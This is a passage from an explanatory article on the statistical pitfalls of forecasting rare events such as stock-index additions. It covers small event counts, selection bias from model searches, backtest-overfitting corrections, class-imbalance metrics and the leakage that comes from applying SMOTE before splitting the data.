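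Bates and colleagues also proved that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on many samples of the same kind better than it estimates the error of the one model the researcher has fitted. An investor has to rely on that one model, whose performance may differ from the average.

In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) simulated a classifier with a true accuracy of 75% and two equally common outcomes. About nine in ten cross-validated estimates fell within 15 percentage points of the true accuracy with 30 rows, 10 points with 100 rows, 6 with 300 and 3 with 1,000. *Validating the Validation* (2019) describes similar simulations for AUROC, in which the error bars were often too narrow. When one outcome is rare, the likely error in recall depends more on the number of events than on the number of rows.

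### Too many predictors for the events

A shortage of events also makes the model itself worse. Even if a predictor is unrelated to joining an index, its average among 20 joiners will differ from its average among other companies by more than 0.44 standard deviations about one time in twenty. With 23 unrelated predictors, about one will show such a difference. A model fitted to these data gives that predictor a weight, which makes forecasts for new companies worse. With 200 joiners, the one-in-twenty threshold falls to 0.14 standard deviations, so the model has less chance variation to fit.

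A long-standing rule of thumb in medical statistics is to have at least ten events per predictor. Agrawal and colleagues used 23 features, so by this rule they would need at least 230 additions, the number that Greenwood and Sammon counted from 2010 to 2020. Every weight that the model estimates should count as a predictor. For example, an "industry" column with 11 categories adds ten weights to a logistic regression.

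Ten is not the right number for every problem, because the need for events also depends on how predictable they are. For logistic regression, statisticians measure fit by comparing the probability that the model gives to the outcomes that occurred with the probability from a model that assigns every company the base rate. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the difference between the logarithms of these two probabilities. A useless predictor raises it by about one point on average. With k predictors, about k points are therefore chance, and the share of the fit that should carry over to new data is roughly

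1 − k ÷ (likelihood-ratio statistic).

If 23 predictors produce a statistic of 46, half of the fit is due to chance. The model's forecasts are then about twice as far from the base rate as they should be, measured in log-odds, the scale on which logistic regression adds up its weighted predictors.

Newer criteria in medical statistics base the required sample size on how much overfitting the researcher will accept, commonly 10%. With 23 predictors, that limit requires a likelihood-ratio statistic of at least 230. At a base rate of 1.7%, perfect forecasts would add about ten points to the statistic per event. A model that achieves 15% of this maximum adds about 1.5 points per event and needs around 150 events, while one that achieves 5% needs about 450. The older rule of ten events per predictor requires 230 events, which is more than enough for the first model but only about half of what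 the second needs.

The calculation requires a researcher to guess, before collecting the data, how well the model will perform, and an optimistic guess makes a small sample look adequate. It also assumes a logistic regression whose predictors the researcher chose in advance. A random forest has no fixed list of weights and can fit far more complicated patterns, so it may need many more events.

### One crash and six others

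Even a pattern that looks stable within one event may be specific to that event. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Where does the criticality live?*, found an example in the market for Bitcoin perpetual futures, which are contracts for betting on Bitcoin's price, often with borrowed money. When the price falls far enough, the exchange forcibly closes losing positions. These sales push the price down further and trigger more closures, a process called a liquidation cascade. The largest on record, on 10 October 2025, wiped out more than $19 billion of positions across the crypto market.

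According to one theory, a market close to a crash recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so each observation correlates more strongly with the one before it. Garcia Seuma looked for this rise in correlation in the days before the October crash, using 39 combinations of settings. The variables included the price, open interest (the total value of outstanding contracts) and the ratio of aggressive buying to aggressive selling. Garcia Seuma then ran the same tests on a crash from August 2024.

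| Variable | October 2025: settings with a significant rise | August 2024: settings with a significant rise |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 4 of 39 | 28 of 39 |
| Open interest | 23 of 39 | 3 of 39 |
| Buying-to-selling ratio | 29 of 39 | 1 of 39 |

The October results suggested that the warning appears in borrowing and order flow but not in the price. The August results showed the reverse. Each crash had about 88,000 one-minute price records, but those records all described a single crash. Testing 39 settings showed that the October result didn't depend on one choice of settings, but it could not show that the result would recur.

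Garcia Seuma then extended the tests to seven crashes from 2022 to 2025. A price warning appeared in five of them, and the October pattern appeared only in October. The other two crashes followed sudden news about tariffs, which suggests that price warnings appear only when a crash builds up gradually. But that explanation came from the same seven crashes, only two of which were sudden. Garcia Seuma acknowledges that it needs testing on crashes outside the study.

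The buying-to-selling ratio did become less variable before all six crashes with usable data. If variability were equally likely to rise or fall, six falls out of six would occur about 1.6% of the time. Garcia Seuma also compared the crashes with 300 ordinary moments in the same market. Before four of the six crashes, variability declined more steeply than in 95% of the ordinary moments, and before the other two the decline was unremarkable. A trader who checked once a day and used that 95% threshold as an alarm would get about 18 false alarms a year, in a market that had fewer than two such crashes a year.

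## Why does the best of many models look better than it is?

Researchers usually try several models and report the one with the highest score. Every score includes some chance error, and in the highest score that error is usually upward. This effect, called selection bias, makes the reported score too high on average, even if the researchers calculated every score correctly.

### Twenty worthless models

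Suppose a researcher scores 20 models on 10 events and 500 non-events, and none of the models can tell the two apart. Each has a true AUROC of 0.5, and by Hanley and McNeil's formula the standard error is about 0.092. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of 20 lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The best model will therefore typically show an AUROC of about

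0.5 + 1.87 × 0.092 = 0.67.

A single worthless model would score 0.67 or higher only about 3% of the time, so a reader who isn't told about the other 19 will take that score as good evidence. The best score exceeds 0.70 in about one search in four. The expected best score rises to 0.73 with 100 worthless models and falls to 0.55 with 20 models but ten times as many events and non-events.

Models trained on the same rows tend to make similar errors, which reduces the bias because error shared by all the models doesn't change their ranking. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the expected best score is 0.5 + 1.87 × 0.092 × √(1 − ρ), which is 0.62 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.55 for 0.9. But shared error can still make every score too high if the ten events happen to suit all 20 models.

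The bias also shrinks when the researcher has few candidates and many events. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a chemistry study, concluded that the bias can be negligible when researchers compare only a few stable models. Agrawal and colleagues compared three types of model on a label with hundreds of members per quarter, so choosing the best of the three probably added little to their F1 of 0.85. The Oslo thesis is more exposed to the bias because it reported the best of several portfolios.

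### Choices that count as trials

A researcher can run a large search using only one type of model. Most models have settings that the researcher must choose, such as the number of trees in a random forest. Tuning means trying different settings and keeping those with the best cross-validation score, so each combination tried is another candidate.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the effect on generated data sets of 40 rows, 20 in each of two groups. The 6,000 predictors were unrelated to the groups, so any classifier's true error rate was 50%. After they tuned one setting of a simple classifier, its cross-validated error averaged 37.8% and was below 30% in 18.5% of the data sets. For a support vector classifier with two tuned settings, the average was 41.7%.

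They also gave a short argument for why this happens. Suppose k settings are equally good, and each error estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. If the estimates are independent, the chance that the lowest estimate is too low is 1 − (1/2)^k, which is 97% for five settings.

Choosing predictors can distort the error estimate more. Suppose a researcher uses the whole data set to find the predictors that best separate joiners from other companies, then cross-validates only the fitting of the model. The rows held out in each fold were already used to choose the predictors. Varma and Simon cite earlier work in which this mistake produced error rates close to zero on data with no real difference between the groups.

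On real data the bias from tuning can be much smaller. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, tested one type of model with two settings on 13 standard data sets. Tuning once on all the data before cross-validation made the error rate look 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points lower than tuning afresh within each fold. The three largest gaps were in three of the four data sets with the fewest training rows. Even the smaller gaps were often about as large as the differences between competing methods, so they could change which method appears best.

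Too much tuning can also make the model itself worse. Cawley and Talbot tuned a more flexible model, step by step, on 1,000 simulated data sets of 64 rows each. The cross-validated error kept falling, but the average true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, because further tuning fitted the peculiarities of each sample.

Reusing a test set has the same effect. The 20 worthless models could be 20 versions of one model, all scored on the same two quarters, which contain about ten additions to the S&P 500. A researcher who keeps the version that scores best has tuned the model on the test set, so its score is no longer out-of-sample.

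### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation, which Bates and colleagues used to estimate the error of cross-validation itself, can also keep the search away from the rows that provide the score. For this purpose it works as follows:

1. Divide the data into outer folds, say five, and set one aside.
2. Carry out the whole search on the other four, including the choice of predictors, settings and type of model, using an inner round of cross-validation.
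3. Fit the winning model on all four folds.
4. Score it once on the fold set aside.
5. Repeat with each of the other folds set aside, and combine the five results.
6. Run the same search on all the data to obtain the model for actual use.

The outer rounds may each choose a different winner, so the combined score describes the search procedure and not one particular model.

When Varma and Simon applied nested cross-validation to their data without a signal, the average error estimate was 54.2%, slightly higher than the true error of 50%. They attributed the gap to training on 39 rows instead of 40, but a smaller training set should make no difference when there is nothing to learn. A more likely cause is that removing one row from two equal groups leaves that row's group one short, which biases the classifier towards the wrong answer for that row. On data with a real signal, the nested estimate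 was 35.3% and the true error was 32.0%. The smaller training set is a plausible explanation for that gap.

When there are few events, chance has a large influence on which candidate the inner search picks. With 20 events and five folds at each level, each outer round sets aside four events and leaves 16 for the search. Each inner round then trains on about 13 events and scores on about three. The full procedure also takes more computation. With 20 candidate settings, it fits 606 models, compared with 101 for ordinary tuning.

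Nested cross-validation removes the selection bias but not the chance error from having only 20 events. It also corrects only for choices made inside the loop, so a researcher who runs it with ten lists of predictors and reports the best result reintroduces the selection bias.

### How fast the bias grows

In *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, Nikolopoulos (2026) simulated much larger searches. A simulated researcher tried up to 1,000 independent trading strategies on 2,520 days of random returns, which no strategy could predict, kept the one whose t-statistic was furthest from zero, and tested it on separate, later days. The t-statistic is the average return divided by its standard error, and a value beyond 1.96 in either direction is conventionally considered significant. Nikolopoulos repeated each search 1,000 times.

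| Strategies tried | Average winning t-statistic | Same strategy on later days | Searches with a significant winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 5.3% |
| 10 | 1.90 | 0.81 | 40.2% |
| 50 | 2.52 | 0.82 | 92.3% |
| 100 | 2.79 | 0.82 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.48 | 0.80 | 100% |

The winning strategy's t-statistic grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of strategies tried, so the early trials inflate it most. Going from 1 strategy to 50 raises it by 1.71, and going from 50 to 1,000 adds only another 0.96. On later days, the winning strategy did no better than one picked at random, however many had been tried.

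To allow for correlation between strategies, Nikolopoulos estimated an effective number of trials, which is the square of the number of strategies divided by the sum of the squared entries in their correlation matrix. When 500 strategies fell into ten groups of near-duplicates, the estimate was about 10, and the average winning t-statistic was 1.90, the same as for ten independent strategies. The estimate was less reliable when the strategies within a group differed more. For a single group of 500 strategies with a correlation of 0.8, the estimate was only 1.6, which implied a winning t-statistic of about 1.0, but the actual average was 2.07.

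Tuning a model's settings showed the same weakness. Nikolopoulos tried 400 combinations of settings for XGBoost on random data. 88% of the winners were significant in the period used to choose them, against 5% on later days, even though the effective number of trials was only about three. Part of the explanation is the cut-off that turns a model's scores into trades. Two models with almost identical scores can still make different trades, because a small difference can move a score across the cut-off. Index forecasters face the same problem when they turn scores into a short list of stocks they expect to join the index.

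A clean test on later data protects against false discoveries, but it can miss real patterns that rarely occur. Nikolopoulos planted a pattern in which large price moves partly continued the next day. The test detected the strongest version of this pattern every time when any move beyond one standard deviation triggered it. When only moves beyond three standard deviations triggered it, which would happen on about three days in the test period, the detection rate fell to 6.5%, close to the rate of about 5% at which a worthless strategy would pass.

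Scores were inflated less in the tests on real data than the simulations might suggest. In a forecast of how much the price of an S&P 500 fund would fluctuate, ordinary cross-validation gave an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.212, and a test in strict time order gave 0.211. Researchers therefore have to measure the bias in each case.

### Correcting for the number of trials

Researchers often judge a trading strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above cash divided by the standard deviation of its returns. They usually calculate it from a backtest, which simulates the strategy on past data. In *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, Bailey and López de Prado (2014) proposed correcting the ratio for the number of strategies tried and for returns that aren't normally distributed.

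The correction starts by calculating the Sharpe ratio that the best of N worthless strategies should reach by luck:

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))].

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For 20 trials, the expression in square brackets is 1.90, close to the 1.87 in the AUROC example. Applied to that example, the method would compare the best model's AUROC with 0.67 instead of 0.5.

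The deflated Sharpe ratio then measures how far the observed ratio, SR, lies above this threshold:

Φ{(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − s × SR + (k − 1) × SR² ÷ 4)}.

Here Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative probability, T is the number of returns, s is their skewness (asymmetry) and k is their kurtosis, which is higher when extreme returns are common. The result lies between 0 and 1, and researchers usually require at least 0.95. The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that N is correct, so a researcher who leaves abandoned strategies out of N gets a threshold that is too low.

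*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) describes a way to check whether the strategy that performs best on one half of the data also does well on the other half. Researchers record the returns of every strategy tried, cut the history into, say, 16 blocks, and form all 12,870 possible sets of eight. For each set, they find the best strategy on those eight blocks and its rank on the other eight. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which that strategy ranks below the median on the other eight blocks. A value near 0.5 means choosing the best strategy was no better than choosing at random, and Bailey and colleagues suggested rejecting anything above 0.05.

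The method needs no assumption about how the strategies work, and it can use any measure that researchers can calculate on half the data, including the AUROC. But it needs a record of every trial. It also gives every split equal weight and can mislead if performance in one block depends strongly on the block before. Because it uses only ranks, a strategy can pass by losing less money than the others.

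Bailey and colleagues argued that a held-out period can't replace such a correction, because its score doesn't reflect how many strategies the researcher tried. The objection is fair if the researcher has looked at the period more than once or already knows how the market behaved in it. But in Nikolopoulos's simulations, a single test on untouched data gave an unbiased result even after 1,000 trials.

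### Searches run by AI agents

An AI agent can write and test a hundred strategies without anyone keeping track of N, the number of trials. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, built a system that records every trial automatically. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies for trading large American stocks, and the system recorded 102 trials in total.

The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 on data from 2017 to 2021, against 1.15 for holding all the stocks. After 102 trials, the luck threshold was 1.21, and the deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.86, short of the required 0.95. On held-out data from 2022 to 2025, the strategy's Sharpe ratio dropped to 0.18. The probability of backtest overfitting had been only 0.01, because most of the other strategies lost money and the best one stayed ahead of them. The Sharpe ratio of the best strategy from Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model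 from Anthropic, also fell, from 0.44 to −0.33.

Gencay also planted a strategy that used the next day's return, which the language models had no way to select. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 on the earlier data and 51.5 on the held-out data, and its deflated Sharpe ratio was 1.00, the maximum. The deflated Sharpe ratio corrects for luck in a search, but this strategy succeeded because of leaked information. The leak was in both periods, so the held-out test could not reveal the error either. Anyone who saw a Sharpe ratio of 35 would suspect an error, but a smaller leak could produce a more believable result.

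A strategy that fails the correction may still work. In five shorter searches with GPT-4.1, every winning strategy made money on the held-out data, but none passed the correction. Gencay calculated that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about 11 years of new data to reach a t-statistic of 2.

### Testing without a fixed end date

An agent can also keep checking a strategy as new data arrive and stop as soon as the result looks significant. Each check is another chance for a lucky result. In *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?*, Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues (2026) proposed a method called Promote that stays valid however often the researcher checks the results.

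To limit the overall risk of a false discovery to 5%, the researcher gives each strategy a share, π, of that risk and fixes its rules before testing it. The shares add up to at most 1. The strategy's evidence score starts at 1, and each new return multiplies it by 1 + λY, where Y is the return after costs, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and λ is a bet size fixed in advance. If the strategy has no edge, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches a level L is at most 1/L. The score must therefore reach 1 ÷ (0.05 × π), which is 480 if 24 strategies have equal shares. A changed strategy needs a new share and starts again from 1, and the shares of abandoned strategies cannot be reused.

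Benhamou and colleagues tested 24 calendar rules, such as buying on Mondays, on 3,000 simulated histories in which no rule had an edge. With repeated ordinary significance tests, at least one rule passed in 94.5% of the histories. With Promote, no rule passed in any of them. They then let an agent choose new candidates from whatever had recently done well in random data. Ordinary tests produced a false approval in 93.1% of runs, compared with 1.8% for Promote. Without the shared budget, Promote's rate was 18.4%.

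This protection makes the method slow. When Benhamou and colleagues planted an edge worth 14.4% a year before costs, Promote found it in 70% of histories, typically after more than nine years. It never found an edge of 4.8% a year. On real market data from 2015 to 2026, no rule came close to the threshold, and the highest evidence score was 1.93. Approval also does not show that an edge still exists, and the guarantee fails if future information leaks into the data.

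Index forecasters would also need years of results. Promote averages the evidence over five bet sizes, the largest of which is 0.35. A forecaster who updated the score once a quarter and achieved the maximum Y of 1 every time would need 26 quarters to reach the threshold of 480. With a single forecast registered in advance, the threshold would be 20, and the same perfect record would reach it in 15 quarters.

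## What does class imbalance do to scores and to attempts to correct it?

Testing a single model once, on untouched data, can still overstate its performance if events are more common in the test sample than in the real market. Suppose 500 companies could join an index in a quarter and five do. The base rate is 1%, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Rare Event Prediction* (Shyalika, Wickramarachchi and Sheth, 2023) classes as extremely rare. Researchers call such a lopsided split between two outcomes class imbalance.

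If five of 500 companies join an index, a model that detects 80% of the joiners and wrongly flags 5% of the other companies will flag, on average, four joiners and 24.75 others. Its precision is then 4 ÷ 28.75, or about 14%. On a test set of 500 joiners and 500 other companies, the same model would flag an average of 400 joiners and 25 others, and its precision would be about 94%.

The link between the two figures is easiest to see in odds:

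precision ÷ (1 − precision) = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [recall ÷ false-alarm rate].

The false-alarm rate is the share of non-events that the model flags. Here recall is 0.80 and the false-alarm rate is 0.05, so a flag multiplies the odds of joining by 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16. Odds of 1 to 99 become 16 to 99, a probability of 14%, and even odds become 16 to 1, a probability of 94%.

| Base rate | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy of never predicting an event |
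|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 0.86 | 87.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 64% | 0.71 | 93.5% | 90% |
| 1% | 14% | 0.24 | 94.9% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 7% | 0.14 | 94.9% | 99.5% |

As the base rate falls, accuracy rises even though a smaller share of the model's picks are right. At a base rate of 1%, half its picks would be right only if it flagged no more than about four of the 495 companies that don't join the index.

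### Tests with too many events

Takeover researchers used to test their models on samples with similar numbers of targets and non-targets, but an investor has to pick targets from the whole market, where few companies receive a bid in any year. Palepu (1986), in *Predicting Takeover Targets*, showed that the balanced samples were part of the reason the forecasts looked so accurate.

A balanced sample can still give a fair estimate of recall and the false-alarm rate if the researcher draws the non-events at random. The formula above then gives the precision, as long as the true base rate is known. But a balanced sample with few events also has few non-events. With five joiners and five others, the example model has a 77% chance of raising no false alarms, which would make its measured precision 100%.

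*StableEval Arena* (Wan, Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows how much a sample rich in events can change a comparison. The benchmark tested AI agents on stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to stay worth one dollar. Each agent received 30 days of hourly market data and had to label the next seven days "stable", "watch" or "stress". The full set had 507 cases, of which 441 were stable, 45 watch and 21 stress. A second, enriched set kept all the watch and stress cases but only 54 of the stable ones. The main score, macro-F1, is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels.

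| Forecast | Macro-F1, enriched set | Macro-F1, full set | Stress cases caught, full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "stable" | 0.207 | 0.310 | 0 of 21 |
| Recent conditions continue | 0.285 | 0.387 | 7 of 21 |
| Logistic regression | 0.207 | 0.402 | 8 of 21 |
| Nanobot (agent) | 0.351 | 0.287 | 2 of 21 |
| LangGraph (agent) | 0.337 | 0.304 | 1 of 21 |

Five of the six agents beat every simple forecast on the enriched set, but none beat the logistic regression or the "recent conditions" rule on the full set. The accuracy figures suggest that this is because the enriched set left out most of the cases in which an agent could raise a false alarm. Nanobot was right in 44% of the enriched cases and 39% of all cases, which implies that it labelled only about 38% of the 387 additional stable cases correctly.

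All six agents missed the same 19 of the 21 stress events. They also missed all three sustained breaks, in which the price stayed at least 1% away from a dollar for three hours, while the "recent conditions" rule caught one. With only 21 events, the Wilson interval for Nanobot's recall runs from 3% to 29%, so its exact rank means little. Every agent ran on Qwen 2.5 72B, a model well behind the best of 2026, and stronger models might do better.

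### AUROC or precision and recall?

The AUROC depends only on how a model ranks events against non-events, so it does not change with the base rate. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued that this makes the AUROC easy to misread. They simulated a classifier on 1,000 events, first with 1,000 non-events and then with 10,000. At the cut-off that caught half the events, the classifier raised 160 false alarms in the first case and 1,600 in the second. Precision fell from about 75% to 25%, while the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate, stayed the same.

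They recommended plotting precision against recall at every cut-off instead. The area under that curve is 1 for a perfect ranking and roughly equal to the base rate for a random one. Using this area instead of AUROC can reverse a ranking of models. Saito and Rehmsmeier ran five gene-finding programs on worm DNA, with 111 true genes among 13,555 candidates. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, and a precision–recall area of 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but nearly twice the precision–recall area, 0.106. A random ranking would have had a precision–recall area of about 0.008.

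Many researchers have concluded that the precision–recall area is simply the better score when events are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim, 167 of them without a citation. They argue that the claim is wrong, and that the two scores differ in how they weigh errors at different points in the ranking. If t is the score of a randomly chosen event, F(t) the false-alarm rate with the cut-off at t, and S(t) the share of all rows above that cut-off, then

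AUROC = 1 − average of F(t),

precision–recall area = 1 − (1 − base rate) × average of [F(t) ÷ S(t)].

Near the top of the ranking S(t) is small, so dividing by it makes each false alarm there count for more.

In the example with five joiners, suppose the model ranks a non-joiner first and a joiner second. Swapping them raises the AUROC by 0.0004 and the precision–recall area by 0.1. If the last of the five joiners is in 101st place, moving it to 100th also raises the AUROC by 0.0004 but raises the precision–recall area by only 0.0001. Adding thousands of non-joiners at the bottom of the list would not affect either change in the precision–recall area.

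So the right score depends on what the forecast is for. McDermott and colleagues recommend the area under the precision–recall curve when false alarms do serious harm and the user will act on only a few top picks. An investor who buys a short list of stocks expected to join the index fits this case. They prefer the AUROC when a missed event is the worse error, or when nobody yet knows how the model will be used. A missed event might be worse for a fund manager who wants to avoid every company about to leave the index.

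Choosing models by precision–recall area can also favour groups in which the event is more common. In simulations with one group at a base rate of 5% and another at 1%, McDermott and colleagues found that maximising this area mainly improved the ranking within the 5% group. Under one search method, the ranking within the 1% group got worse. An index forecaster could have the same problem if companies moving up from a mid-cap index join far more often than companies from outside it.

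Much of the dispute arises because Saito and Rehmsmeier asked what a reader can learn about a finished model, while McDermott and colleagues asked how to choose between models. An investor assessing a finished model learns more from the base rate and the model's precision and recall at the cut-off actually used than from the area under either the ROC or the precision-recall curve.

### A score for very rare events

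The cut-off that maximises F1 changes as events become rarer. Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, measured this on consumer loans, 6.6% of which ended in serious delinquency. He kept the model's forecasts fixed and removed delinquent loans from the test data until they made up 0.1% of it. The best cut-off ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 across these samples. A lender using this cut-off would change its policy drastically even though the model stayed the same.

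His alternative is

recall ÷ [α × false-alarm rate + (1 − α)],

where the user sets α between 0 and 1, and a higher value penalises false alarms more. The base rate does not appear, so the best cut-off should stay put as events become rarer. On the loan data it averaged between 0.01 and 0.04, depending on α. In absolute terms it moved much less than the cut-off for F1. Relative to its average it varied slightly more, so the improvement is smaller than it first appears.

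Because the new score leaves out the base rate, it can also rank a list higher despite many more false alarms. Suppose the example model uses a stricter cut-off, with a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. It then flags three joiners and about 2.5 other companies, for a precision of 55%. With α at 0.5, the stricter list scores 1.19 and the original list, with its 25 false alarms, scores 1.52. F1 ranks the stricter list higher, at 0.57 against 0.24. The new score does so only when α is above about 0.88.

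Nikolopoulos justifies the score by assuming that missing an event does more harm the rarer the event is. That may be reasonable for a bank supervisor, but a correct forecast of an index change doesn't earn a trader more just because such changes are rare. Traders should therefore be more selective about which forecasts they act on as the base rate falls.

### Artificial events

Many researchers try to remove the imbalance from the training data. Random undersampling discards non-events until the two groups are equal, and random oversampling duplicates events. SMOTE, short for synthetic minority oversampling technique, creates new events by interpolation:

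1. Take a real event and find its nearest neighbours among the other events, usually five, according to their predictors.
2. Pick one neighbour and calculate the difference between the two in every predictor.
3. Multiply the differences by a random number between 0 and 1.
4. Add the result to the first event's values.

If one joiner is worth $30 billion and trades 2 million shares a day, its neighbour is worth $34 billion and trades 3 million, and the random number is 0.25, the artificial joiner is worth $31 billion and trades 2.25 million.

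With only five joiners, each has four possible neighbours. Matching the 495 non-joiners would take 490 artificial joiners, all on the ten straight lines that connect the five real ones. These give the model more rows to fit but no information about any other joiner.

Creating artificial joiners before splitting the data can inflate the test scores. Suppose the researcher creates the 490 artificial joiners and then puts a random fifth of the 990 rows in the test set. On average, one real joiner lands there. SMOTE used that company as one end of the line for about two fifths of the artificial joiners, or 196 rows, and about 157 of these end up in the training set. A flexible model can recognise the test company from these near-copies. The test set also contains about 98 artificial joiners, so half of its rows are events, and precision is too high for the reason given at the start of this section.

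Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, demonstrated the effect on 10,000 random points. They labelled a tenth of the points as events at random, so no model could predict the labels. When they applied SMOTE before splitting the data, the test AUROC was 0.95. When they applied SMOTE only to the training data, it was 0.48, and without SMOTE it was 0.49.

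They then rebuilt eleven published studies that had reported near-perfect results in predicting premature birth from electrical recordings of the uterus. The data set had 300 recordings, 38 of them from premature births. Six of the studies had reported an AUROC for the full set of recordings.

| Model | Published | Rebuilt, oversampling before the split | Rebuilt, oversampling after the split | Rebuilt, no oversampling |
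|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| AdaBoost | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Random forest | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Support vector machine | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Neural network | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Quadratic discriminant | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Vandewiele and colleagues came close to the published results only when they oversampled before splitting the data. They had to fill in some missing details of the original methods, but small differences in those details could hardly explain a drop from 0.99 to 0.54.

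The same mistake makes predicted probabilities look more accurate than they are. *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, a study of models based on medical images, measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Oversampling too early made the score look better by as much as 0.184. For undersampling, which creates no copies, the largest bias was 0.043.

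### Does rebalancing help when done correctly?

The safe procedure is to split the data first, rebalance only the training part, and leave the test part at its natural base rate. In cross-validation, the researcher repeats this in every fold. That removes the leak, but the rebalanced model may be no better than one trained on the original data.

Vandewiele and colleagues found that oversampling after the split raised the AUROC in all eleven studies. They put the gain at roughly 3 to 10% and cite a comparison on 104 other data sets with average gains of 4 to 10%. Their own evidence is weak, however. All eleven results come from the same 38 premature births, and in seven of the eleven the AUROC without oversampling was below 0.5, so much of the gain only brought it back up to the level of guessing.

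van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, found no such benefit for logistic regression. They simulated 24 situations, 2,000 times each, with base rates of 30%, 10% and 1%. Undersampling, duplication and SMOTE never gave a higher median AUROC than the original data. Undersampling often gave a lower one, especially with few events and many predictors. In the five-joiner example, it would discard 490 of the 495 non-joiners and leave ten rows.

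Rebalancing also made the predicted probabilities far too high. A model is well calibrated if about 10% of the companies it gives a 10% chance of joining do join. Training on equal numbers of events and non-events when the true base rate is 1% multiplies the predicted odds by about 99. A company with a true chance of 14% then gets a prediction of 94%, the same jump as in the precision example. In the simulations with a 1% base rate, predicted odds were typically at least 90 times too high.

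Class weights have a similar effect. The researcher keeps every row but weights errors on events more heavily, for example 99 times as much. In logistic regression, this produces the same fit as entering each event 99 times. The review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* describes a case in which researchers weighted people who died by suicide 124 times as heavily as those who did not, and the predicted risks were badly calibrated.

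*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested the objection that models more complex than the 2022 study's logistic regression might benefit more from rebalancing. It used ten medical data sets with 605,842 patients, and its models included random forests, boosted trees and neural networks. The median change in AUROC was between −0.002 and −0.01, depending on the method, and the Brier score worsened by 0.029 to 0.080. The paper also describes a 2025 simulation study by Carriero and colleagues, in which rebalancing led several types of model to overestimate risk and standard recalibration could not fully repair the damage.

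One exception was a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care, where undersampling raised the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91. But the area under the precision–recall curve fell from 0.22 to 0.19, and the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118. The data set had 3.7 million rows, so enough non-events remained to train the forest after most were removed.

Index forecasts more closely resemble another of the ten, on deaths from heart disease among 5,636 people, about 3% of whom died. The AUROC of a logistic regression on that data fell from 0.73 to 0.65 with undersampling and to 0.62 with SMOTE. Andersen and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to very small, highly imbalanced data sets. They tested only full balance, and a milder adjustment might do less harm. Still, a forecaster with a few dozen events has little reason to expect SMOTE to help. The broader review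 planned in *Resampling methods for class imbalance in clinical prediction models* will cover studies from 2009 to 2024 and should show whether small samples differ.

### Moving the cut-off

Rebalancing often appears to work because researchers compare models at the default cut-off of 50%. At a base rate of 1%, a well-calibrated model rarely gives any company a 50% chance, so it predicts no events and has a recall of zero. Rebalancing inflates the model's probabilities, so many of them exceed 50%.

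Lowering the cut-off has the same effect without new data. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues compared the two approaches on 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, about 20% of which were malignant. With a cut-off of 50%, logistic regression trained on the original data detected 31% of the cancers. They then either lowered the cut-off to 19%, the share of cancers in the training data, or rebalanced the data and kept the cut-off at 50%. Both approaches detected 69 to 75% of the cancers and correctly cleared 74 to 78% of the other women.

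An investor can set the cut-off from the expected gain on a correct pick and the expected loss on a wrong one. If a correct pick earns 2.7% after trading costs and a wrong one loses 0.3%, buying is profitable on average when the stock's chance of joining the index exceeds 0.3 ÷ (2.7 + 0.3), or 10%. This works only if the probabilities are well calibrated. An investor could instead search the data for the cut-off with the highest F1, but the result is unstable when there are few events. In Nikolopoulos's loan data with 42 delinquent loans, the best cut-off varied widely from one resample to the next and often exceeded 0.70.

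### Corrections to logistic regression

Sometimes a researcher has good reason to train on a sample with too many events. Collecting data by hand is expensive, so it makes sense to include every joiner and only some of the other companies. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, set out a correction for this case. After fitting the model, the researcher subtracts

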